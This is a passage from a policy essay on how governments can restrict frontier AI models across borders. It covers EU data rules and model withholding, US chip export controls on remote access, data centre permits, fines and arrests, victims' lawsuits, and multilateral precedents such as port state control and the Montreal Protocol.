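Data protection rules, especially those on training with personal data, were the main regulatory obstacle, and they affected images, audio and live video more than text. The GDPR is thus both the standard example of the Brussels effect and the main reason companies kept models from Europeans. A company can build a privacy setting once and use it in every country, but if a rule puts the training data in doubt, the company may need a different model, and holding back the existing one can be cheaper.

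Britain kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, yet companies withheld fewer models there than in the EU. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If so, a regulator can reduce withholding by explaining its rules sooner, without relaxing them. In July 2026 the European Parliament was considering changes that would make data rules easier for AI developers to follow (Markeviciute 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

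Most of the delays did not keep Europeans from the best model available. The study identified the most capable model at each point using an index from Epoch AI. Britain never had to wait for it. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although software developers there could use the model from the first day. In the worked example above, a 71-day delay would cost the company about 4.9 of the 25 it earns in the regulated market each year, far less than it would lose by staying away for good.

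GovAI's study has not gone through formal peer review, and its judgments about causes are tentative. Companies that dislike a law have a reason to blame it for delays that have other causes. The study covers only four American developers and counts each release equally, however important the model. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, but the Act's rules for models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The study measures how often companies withheld models, but it cannot show how often EU rules spread, because it does not record whether the models that arrived on time had been changed to suit European rules or whether Americans received the same changes.

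Delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or Britain, though some offered their most sensitive models only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater obstacle for Europeans than European regulation, citing mainly the June order against Anthropic's models.

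In September 2026, however, Apple launched a new version of its Siri assistant in Britain but not in the EU or China. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* reports that the exact reasons were unknown. Ben Wood, an analyst at CCS Insight, blamed a conflict between EU rules and Apple's closed systems, including the private servers that process users' requests. Apple built the assistant with Google, which sells its own AI models in Europe, so the obstacle was probably Apple's service rather than the underlying model. One product does not reverse the trend that GovAI found, but the new Siri was still unavailable in the EU a month after the Commission gained its powers over models.

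### Forecasts and the evidence since

Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before the Act had rules for general-purpose models. They expected both forms of the Brussels effect for parts of the law. They thought the de facto effect was most likely for large American companies selling systems that the Act calls high-risk, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where products already differ by region. They also suggested that developers of general-purpose models might follow EU requirements by default, so that their customers' products would comply.

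Nobody can check the main part of this forecast yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. The suggestion about general-purpose models has proved more relevant.

Almada and Radu, writing when the Act was nearly final, expected it to have a limited effect abroad. They thought the bans on particular uses would not spread at all, because a company can keep selling a banned system where it is legal. The rules for systemic-risk models seemed more likely to spread. Their larger worry was that companies and governments everywhere might take the Act as proof of good practice and neglect harms that it handles badly. The Act treats AI as a product whose risk is the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity, and many rights violations are hard to measure this way. This concern matters less for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where likelihood and severity are at least the right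 things to estimate.

Crum doubts that one rulebook will prevail. He argues that the risks of AI are much less certain than those of earlier digital technology, so governments will experiment, watch one another and copy selectively. The EU would then be one influence among several and also learn from others.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models offers some evidence on the de facto effect. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. An April version of the list had 28 names, and the eight that later disappeared were all small organisations.

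Meta refused to sign the code. Euronews (2025) reported that its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, claimed it created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". According to TechInformed, the first list of signatories contained no Chinese companies, and the September list had none either. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in another way.

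Signing is a promise to the EU and does not oblige a company to do anything for customers elsewhere. But much of the safety chapter covers how a developer assesses and manages the risks of the model itself, so the work is likely to benefit everyone who uses that model. The signatures are therefore moderately good evidence of a de facto effect for the leading American developers, and no evidence of one for Meta or the Chinese companies. They do not show how much of this work the developers would have done anyway, since several had their own safety policies before the code existed.

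The duty to publish a summary of the training data allows a more direct test, because people in every country can read a summary once it is online. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin looked for these summaries when the Commission's enforcement powers began. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that the existing summaries were very hard to find. Researchers came across the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. Many developers had thus done the minimum or less, even on a duty that requires no change to the model.

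*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, is more optimistic. It relies on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, which found that nearly half of those citing the Act in public disclosures were headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States. But a company may cite the Act because it fears a fine in Europe, without changing anything it does elsewhere, and the article concedes that influence is not the same as impact.

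Governments have been slower than companies to follow the EU. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, found in 2025 that the Act had inspired few laws abroad. Peru had adopted similar rules but lacked the means to supervise them, and proposals like it in Canada and Brazil had not become law. Norway planned to adopt the Act itself, while Switzerland preferred small changes to its existing laws. South Korea borrowed the Act's language about risk and transparency but required no outside audit before release, and its highest fine, 30 million won (about €21,000), is too small to influence a frontier developer. CEPA also says a serious accident could still lead governments to draw on the Act, as thalidomide led them to draw on American drug law.

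Other critics think the spread of EU rules is real and harmful. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from an American think tank that often opposes technology regulation, calls it a form of coercion and urges poorer countries to write more flexible rules. The objection has some force when a government copies a law that it lacks the staff to enforce. It is weaker against the de facto effect, in which foreign customers receive a tested model without their government copying any law.

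US state laws on frontier models now impose some of the same duties as the EU AI Act, such as reporting serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the two up to June 2026, finds that governments increasingly agree on the broad outline but still disagree on definitions and scope. For example, the computation thresholds in the Act and the state laws differ by a factor of ten.

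## Holds on a developer through chips, assets and courts

The EU AI Act has little hold on a developer willing to give up the European market, and a home country loses much of its power once a company has left. But a developer still needs advanced chips and data centers to run them in, and its managers and money have to be somewhere. A state that controls any of these can put pressure on the developer without being its home or one of its markets.

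### American law along the chip supply chain

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use for frontier models. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced of these machines. Google designs its own AI chips but also relies on TSMC to manufacture them.

The foreign direct product rule extends American export law along most of this chain. Under the rule, a product made entirely abroad can need an American export licence if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories depend on American machines and design software, so the United States can control the sale of a Taiwanese chip to a buyer in Norway. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the control continues after the chip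 becomes part of a foreign server.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export controls to more foreign-made products with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the package exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had adopted matching controls. The United States therefore needs help from a few other governments, and was willing to exempt them in return.

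### The remote access rule of November 2026

Before November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could rent time on them abroad. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to an expert interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

BIS released an interim rule against this practice on 16 November. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November and works as follows:

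1. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies headquartered in about two dozen restricted countries, including China, Russia and Iran.
2. The total covers linked data centres and foreign subsidiaries of those companies. Katten adds that it also covers customers elsewhere who train models for them.
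3. The supplier must be able to show how the data centre checks its customers. If the centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use.
4. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its operator needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer.

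A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of these chips exceed the threshold, as do five racks of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

Twelve million TPP, or about 750 H100s, is far less than a frontier training cluster has. Meta used about 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and the work took about 31 million chip-hours. With 750 chips, it would have taken nearly five years. Twelve million TPP is 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take more than ten years if the chips averaged 40% of that speed.

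Smaller training runs fit under the limit more easily. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the base model for R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A run of that size would take 750 chips about five months, although the company would also need computing power for experiments.

### Conditions attached to computing power

The rule shows that a government can attach conditions to chips and enforce them after delivery, in a data centre it does not own. The United States could use the same method against any developer whose model it had refused, by requiring a licence to provide that developer with large amounts of computing power. The restriction would still apply if the developer moved to France or Canada, for as long as it needed these chips.

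The November rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it covers a Chinese company training a harmless translation model but not a French company training a dangerous model on the same chips. Its main exception based on use is for systems that recommend products or content, and BIS does not have to consider whether a model is safe.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The Remote Access Security Act would give the agency authority to regulate such rentals, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes, but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has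 authority for every part of the rule.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies can still rent computing power there, as The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* points out. A company could also rent fewer chips from each of several unconnected centres. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results, but well for running many copies of a finished model.

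BIS also has to find violations in other countries. It has said it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that penalties could include import restrictions. Such threats may win cooperation, but using the controls widely gives other countries a reason to develop their own chips. The controls can also affect allies. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli chip designers face immediate disruption under the November rule unless they already have BIS approval.

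### Data centres and the elections of November 2026

A data centre cannot move, and its owner needs land, electricity and local permits. Those permits became harder to get after the American elections of 3 November 2026. Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

Ohio had 21 of the data centre measures. Granville and Urbana banned data centres outright, while Conneaut and Defiance banned those using more than 25 megawatts, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. If an H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 25 megawatts can power about 18,000 of them. That is slightly more than Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, so a town with this limit could still host a training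 run that was large by 2024 standards.

Estimates of how much permit pauses would affect data center construction vary widely. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, counts the capacity that new governors could pause. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates how much capacity pauses would delay. Rystad expects 121 gigawatts of new capacity from 2027 to 2030, and estimates that a new permit pause in Texas until September 2027 would delay only about 3 gigawatts. The delay is small because many announced projects were unlikely to go ahead anyway, and only 16% of the capacity Rystad expects still needs approval. If the pauses lasted another year, they would delay more than 10 gigawatts.

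Data center projects due in 2028 are the most exposed to local opposition. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, expect the United States to add 62 gigawatts of data center capacity that year, most of it not yet under construction. State law often protects projects that already have approval, so local governments, like nuclear regulators, have the most power before construction begins.

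Some companies may build abroad instead. Sunnucks reports in *Data center diaspora* that Alphabet announced a $15 billion data centre investment in Malaysia the day after the election. Alphabet must have planned this before the vote, and an executive quoted in the article expects "diversification, not an exodus". Training is easier to move than services that answer users, because no user is waiting for a reply during training. The November chip rule also makes expanding in Malaysia easier for an American company than for a foreign competitor, since the American company needs no licence under the new country restrictions if its supplier files monthly reports.

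Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Their measures may slow AI development as a whole, but a local limit applies equally to developers whose models were approved and those whose models were refused. A state that wanted to use data centres to enforce a veto would need to set conditions on what the centres' customers do, as well as on where builders put the centres.

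### Why chip controls miss small users

Running a finished model takes a tiny share of the chips needed to train it. A data centre just under the November threshold could run more than 90 copies of a model with a trillion weights, each serving many users at once.

Developers can also spend more computing power on each answer instead of on training. Ansari argues that an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in one design might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in another that tries many answers or reasons for longer. None of the EU, American and British training thresholds he compares imposes a duty based on the computing used for answers.

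Training a model on a larger model's outputs makes training cheaper still. In January 2025 researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere published s1, a model trained on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers generated by one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and s1 beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model on competition mathematics. The researchers started from an open Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained at much greater expense, so s1 does not show that a frontier model can be built from scratch that quickly. But once a strong open model exists, chip controls can do little to stop people from improving it.

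Chip controls can still limit the size of a business. Serving tens of millions of customers takes many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. These controls therefore work better against the commercial service of a company that was refused approval than against a criminal who needs only one server.

### Fines, frozen accounts and arrests

A state that does not control chips may still be able to reach some of a developer's assets. If the developer has a local subsidiary, the state can fine that subsidiary, freeze its bank accounts or seize its property. Courts may also hold a subsidiary responsible for its parent's conduct. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer harmed by a truck cartel could sue a manufacturer's Spanish subsidiary for its German parent's part in the cartel, provided that the subsidiary's business was connected to the violation.

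In 2024 the social network X refused Brazilian court orders to block certain user accounts. In August it closed its Brazilian office, saying that Justice Alexandre de Moraes had threatened its local representative with arrest. Moraes then froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet provider that Elon Musk also controls, and ordered internet providers to block X. In September he had about $3.3 million transferred from the two companies' accounts to the state. X appointed a new representative, complied with the orders and paid its fines, and Brazil restored access in October.

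Brazil's leverage came from its large market as well as the frozen money, so the case does not show how well seizures work alone. Taking money from Starlink was legally controversial because it was a separate company with other shareholders. Such methods can discourage companies from keeping staff or money in a country, which weakens the state's hold in later disputes.

A state can also arrest a manager who enters its territory. French police detained Pavel Durov, founder of the Dubai-based messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024. Judges placed him under formal investigation over crimes committed through the service and barred him from leaving France. In September Telegram announced it would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of rule-breaking users in response to valid legal requests. It said its policy had hardly changed, so the arrest's effect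 is hard to measure.

A state could prosecute a manager for a clear offence, such as lying to a regulator or releasing a model in defiance of an order. Its case would be weaker if the company had released the model lawfully in another country and blocked local users. Arresting people for such releases would also encourage other governments to arrest that state's citizens in return.

### How the United States reached Binance

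Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, started in China in 2017, soon moved its operations to Japan and later declined to name a headquarters. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

American prosecutors reached Binance through its American customers. In 2019 Binance announced that it would block Americans and helped launch a separate exchange for them. But it kept many of its most valuable American customers on the main exchange and helped some of them hide their location, according to the Justice Department. Its system also matched American users with people in Iran, causing at least $898 million in trades that broke American sanctions.

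In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to offences involving money laundering controls, unlicensed money transfers and sanctions. It agreed to pay over $4.3 billion, leave the American market completely and accept an independent monitor. Zhao flew to Seattle, pleaded guilty to a related charge and resigned as chief executive. He later served four months in prison.

A company without a home country can therefore still be vulnerable to American prosecutors, especially if it needs banks that fear them. An AI developer that claimed to block Americans while helping large American customers evade the block would be taking a similar risk. One that kept Americans out in good faith would be much harder to prosecute.

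However, Binance had served Americans for about six years before its guilty plea, and it kept operating in other countries afterwards. Punishment that comes years later may deter other developers, but it cannot prevent the harm from a dangerous model already in use. President Trump's pardon of Zhao in October 2025 may have weakened the deterrent.

### Lawsuits by people who were harmed

Victims can sue a developer even if no regulator has refused its model. The threat of paying compensation gives the company a reason to reduce risks, but only up to the value of the assets courts can reach.

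If a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million, and a company that would have to pay in full has reason to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. If courts could collect only $500 million from the company, its expected payment would be $5 million, and safety work costing $20 million would cost more than it saved the company. Lawsuits therefore provide the least protection against disasters that would bankrupt the developer.

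The victim also needs a court that can hear the case. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that New Jersey's courts could not hear a worker's claim against the British manufacturer of a machine that had injured his hand there. The company had sold its machines through an American distributor and had not specifically targeted New Jersey. This defence would be harder to use for a developer with thousands of paying subscribers in a state than for one whose open model someone there had downloaded.

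A compensation award can be easier to enforce abroad than a regulator's fine. Courts generally refuse to collect another country's penalties, but many will enforce a judgment in favour of an injured person. Within the European Union, a Danish judgment of this kind is enforceable in Ireland, where many American technology companies have subsidiaries.

A new EU directive on defective products covers software, including AI systems, sold after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person may be able to claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it offers little help against someone who posts a model's weights as a hobby.

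### New York's law and developers elsewhere

New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models that companies develop or operate even partly in the state. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed this ban.

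Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company subject to the main duties, $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue, so the law relies more on publicity and companies' wish to avoid a dispute with the state's attorney general than on the fines.

A US state can regulate how products sold there are made, even if they come from elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although almost all the pork sold in California came from other states. Farmers in Iowa had to change their methods or give up Californian customers. By the same reasoning, a state could probably require safety tests for models sold there, wherever the developer was based, unless federal law prevented it.

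### What a small state has

| Hold | What the state needs | What a small state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A supplier that other countries cannot replace | Usually nothing; the Netherlands is an exception because of ASML |
| Data centres | Sites on its own territory | Refuse permits or electricity, or set conditions for customers |
| Fines and seizures | The developer's money or property | Take what is there, which may be very little |
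| Arrests | A manager who visits and a clear offence | Arrest the manager, at the risk of a dispute with a stronger country |
| Compensation | Local victims and assets that a court can reach | Let victims sue, with wider enforcement if the state is in the EU |

Singapore has more than 70 data centres, which gives it some control over developers that use them. Malaysia has gone further towards supervising its data centres. Its trade minister said in November that they would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Governments need such information to check whether a customer is training a model they have refused.

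But these countries depend on the United States for chips. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* reports that operators without American owners now need licences for new advanced chips, and that one adviser expected months of delays. If Singapore imposed strict safety conditions on its data centres, a developer could rent computing power elsewhere, and Singapore would lose the business.

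The Netherlands has a much stronger position because chipmakers cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines elsewhere. It has kept these machines out of China since 2019, after pressure from the United States. Even this power works slowly against a developer, because withholding a machine reduces the supply of new chips over several years, and the developer can keep using existing chips and finished models.

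## Refusals made by several countries together

A small state has little leverage over a developer through chips or assets, but several states can agree to shut out anyone who ignores their common rules. Governments have done this for decades with unsafe ships and chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### Inspecting foreign ships in port

A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, is mainly responsible for its safety, so an owner can register it in a lenient country. In March 1978 the supertanker Amoco Cadiz, which flew the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled its oil. The public outcry led European governments to expand a narrow agreement on crews' working conditions to cover safety and pollution, according to *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*, from the International Association of Ports and Harbors (IAPH). Fourteen maritime authorities signed the broader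 agreement in January 1982.

Under the original *Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (1982), each member country's maritime authority promised to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that visited its ports in a year. Inspectors check a ship's papers first and look further if papers are missing or the ship seems unsafe. They can hold a dangerous ship in port until the owner removes the hazard. If a ship calls at four of these countries and each inspects a quarter of its visitors at random, the chance that at least one inspects the ship is 1 − 0.75<sup>4</sup>, or about 68%.

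Some countries have not joined the safety treaties that inspectors apply. Their ships get "no more favourable treatment" than others and always receive a detailed inspection, so an owner gains nothing in European ports by registering in one of these countries. The signatories also wanted to avoid distorting competition between ports, since a port that inspected strictly on its own could lose ships to a laxer neighbour.

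The Paris MoU, an agreement on port state control, now has 27 members, including Canada, and has suspended Russia. According to *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, members must inspect every visiting ship in the top priority class and can ban ships that inspectors have repeatedly detained.

The evidence that ship inspections prevent accidents is mixed. *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections* (Knapp and Franses, 2008) used records of 183,819 inspections to compare ships that had accidents with similar ships that did not. Inspections reduced the probability of an accident more in South America, the Indian Ocean and Australia than in northern Europe. Detaining a ship mostly made no significant difference. Knapp and Franses blame poor coordination between regions, which can lead several of them to inspect the same ship within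 a short time.

Inspectors also miss many dangerous ships. More than 70% of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had no inspection in the same year, according to a study covered by TradeWinds. This figure does not show how many accidents inspectors prevented on the ships they visited.

### The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade

CFCs and halons, chemicals once common in refrigerators, aerosols and fire extinguishers, do the same damage to the ozone layer wherever people release them. As with AI harm that crosses borders, a few careless countries could undo everyone else's work. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, members agreed to cut their own production and use, and to restrict trade with non-members:

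- They banned imports of the main chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993.
- They banned imports from non-members of listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.
- They agreed to discourage exports of technology for making the chemicals, and to stop subsidising such exports.

UNEP's *Article 4*, which sets out these rules, lets members exempt a non-member that proves it is meeting the same limits, so a country could keep trading with the members without joining.

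By 1997 the Montreal Protocol had 163 members. *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), an evaluation by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, reports that use of CFCs and halons fell by 88% in the European Union and 85% in Japan between 1986 and 1994. Use almost ended in the United States, but it nearly doubled in China and almost tripled in India because developing countries had ten more years to comply.

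South Korea is the best evidence that the trade limits worked. It was making more of its own CFCs each year and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it also exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and members of the Montreal Protocol were considering a ban on goods made with CFCs. South Korea joined in 1992. India and China would join only if they received money, and the members created a fund that set aside an extra $80 million for the two countries.

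The evaluation found very few documented cases of factories moving to escape the Protocol. It could not separate the effect of the trade limits from that of the fund, public concern and the arrival of substitutes, many of which proved cheaper than expected. AI differs in an important way, because a country that refuses a frontier model may have no safer substitute that does the same work, whereas countries that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators.

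Members also struggled to enforce the limits on each other. Smugglers moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year in the late 1990s, often by passing off new chemicals as recycled ones, which members could still trade. Members responded by requiring licences for imports and exports. According to EIA (2025), an environmental campaign group, a later review of 20 countries found that their licensing systems varied widely and hardly anyone had checked whether they worked.

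### Certifying countries instead of companies

In August 2023 Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a similar scheme for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. It would work as follows:

1. States create an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. The organisation checks each country's oversight and certifies the country, not its companies or their models.
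3. Certified countries ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if AI went into making them.
4. Certified countries also stop exporting important inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified ones.

The organisation could require a country to adopt both bans before certifying it, so every new member would close another market to those outside.

Aviation works partly this way. American officials rate a foreign country's aviation regulator, and the rating affects all of that country's airlines. When they downgraded Mexico in 2021, its airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in 2023.

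Whether a country joins depends on how many others have joined. Suppose good oversight would cost a country 10 a year, and losing access to every foreign market and supplier would cost it 40. If the members make up a share s of the world economy, staying out costs roughly 40 × s, so the country gains by joining once s passes 25%. If a fund like the Protocol's pays 4 of the 10, that threshold falls to 15%. A major power with a large home market and its own chips might lose only 12 by being shut out completely. Without help from the fund, it would stay out until the members made up 83% of the world economy.

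The inspectors would have an easier job than a regulator that examines every model, because they would mainly look at a country's laws, its staff and a sample of its decisions. But they would still rely on what governments told them. By August 1997, only 43 of the Montreal Protocol's members had reported their figures for 1996. Governments may also know little, as Australia did before OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach.

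The import ban would be the hardest part to enforce. Experts advised the Protocol's members in 1993 that goods made with CFCs often kept no detectable trace of them, and the members dropped the idea of banning such goods. Software written with an uncertified model may likewise look no different from other software. Members could more easily ban access to the model itself, but that ban would have the same gaps as Italy's block on ChatGPT.

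### How few countries would have to act

The leading developers and chip suppliers are in a handful of countries, so the number needed depends on what the group wants to stop.

| Aim | Countries needed | What would still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a leading American closed model, including its internal use | The United States | Similar models from other countries |
| Stop the most capable new models from almost all leading developers | The United States and China | Smaller developers elsewhere, and weights already public |
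| Cut off the supply of advanced chips | The United States, with help from Taiwan and the Netherlands | Installed chips, and chips China makes itself |
| Make a refusal cost more than the safety work | Enough buyers to outweigh the cost of that work | Internal use, and sales to everyone else |

If China stayed out of a certification scheme, the members could still deny it chips and customers, as the United States partly does already. Without the United States, the scheme would lose its strongest means of enforcement. Dutch control over chipmaking machines would work too slowly to replace American controls, and Taiwan, which could withhold chips, depends on the United States for its defence. The remaining members would have to rely mainly on their value as customers.

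### A refusal by two powers or by many buyers

A refusal shared by the United States and China would cover training and internal use as well as sales. It would also remove the argument that a pause only helps the other side. But the two governments would struggle to trust each other, because neither lets the other inspect its developers and whichever one cheated could gain a lead. They would probably agree most easily to refuse models with abilities that threaten both, such as helping criminals attack computers or make biological weapons. The American order of June and China's October proposal both aimed partly at hacking tools.

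Members of a large group of host countries would need to trust each other less, because each could see whether the model was still on sale in the others. Together they could make safety work worthwhile for the developer and require test results, including those for internal models, as a condition of sale. But they could not stop internal use or attacks from outside the group, and they probably could not stop military use either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that laws in such countries often exempt defence and national security.

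### Where cooperation stands in late 2026

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would share, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said both governments would first need to make their own developers report serious incidents. He and other experts expected at most a notification system, not joint regulation.

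The two governments also want different things from the talks. Beijing prefers to give the United Nations the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump has been reluctant to add safeguards that might make the United States lose its lead. On 10 November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). If they do, each regulator could learn from the other's tests without having to follow the other's decision.

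Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described does not affect the release of commercial models. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

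Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued its new rule on remote access to chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. Under Trager's scheme, a country could regain access to chips by improving its oversight. The American rule does not depend on how careful a developer is, so it gives China no reason to accept inspections in exchange for access.

People at the AI companies also called for coordination. In July more than a thousand people working at AI developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government for a way to slow development (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). In September Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside the leading developers, that those developers agree on common safety standards, and that democratic and authoritarian governments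 coordinate. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his call for a slowdown, according to Fladgate. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that developers already had good reasons to move at a safe pace.

By late October OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's models, but only those already on sale. The agreement would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The federal law that Amodei proposed on 30 November could not control how fast Chinese developers advance. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has promised to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating models. This cooperation could lead to a group of host countries, though she did not propose joint refusals.

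### Objections to acting together

Countries can take years to agree on joint limits. Talks on limiting CFCs began in 1981, and the Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, whereas open AI models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. The Protocol's members partly solved this problem by allowing themselves to tighten existing limits without a new treaty, through decisions that bind every member after six months. Even six months would be too slow for a model that is about to go on sale. An AI body could act in time only if governments let its officials stop a release first and review the decision later. Governments that disliked the sudden American order against Anthropic might not want to give foreign officials a similar power.

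Common rules can also protect the companies and countries that write them from competition. Amodei asked for an exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Countries could similarly misuse certification by setting standards that only their own regulators had the resources to meet. This risk is smaller if outsiders can trade once they prove that they meet the standard, as under the Montreal Protocol, and if members judge the proof fairly.

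A group that uses one test may also make the same mistake everywhere. If it wrongly refuses a useful model, no member will see the model working safely in another member country and reconsider. If it wrongly approves a harmful one, the group will have no member without the model for comparison. In 1961, the lack of injured children in the United States, which had not approved thalidomide, helped to identify the drug as the cause. The Montreal Protocol kept some variety by fixing the cuts and letting each country choose its methods, such as taxes, quotas or bans. Trager's scheme would also keep some, since each certified regulator would still judge models for itself.

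That freedom would let a dangerous model out through the most lenient regulator. Members could prevent this by agreeing that one country's refusal stops a release in all of them. In the earlier example of five regulators that each have a 90% chance of refusing a dangerous model, at least one would almost certainly refuse. But if each regulator also wrongly refused one safe model in ten, the group would block about 41% of safe models, so members would need a quick way to overrule a mistaken refusal.
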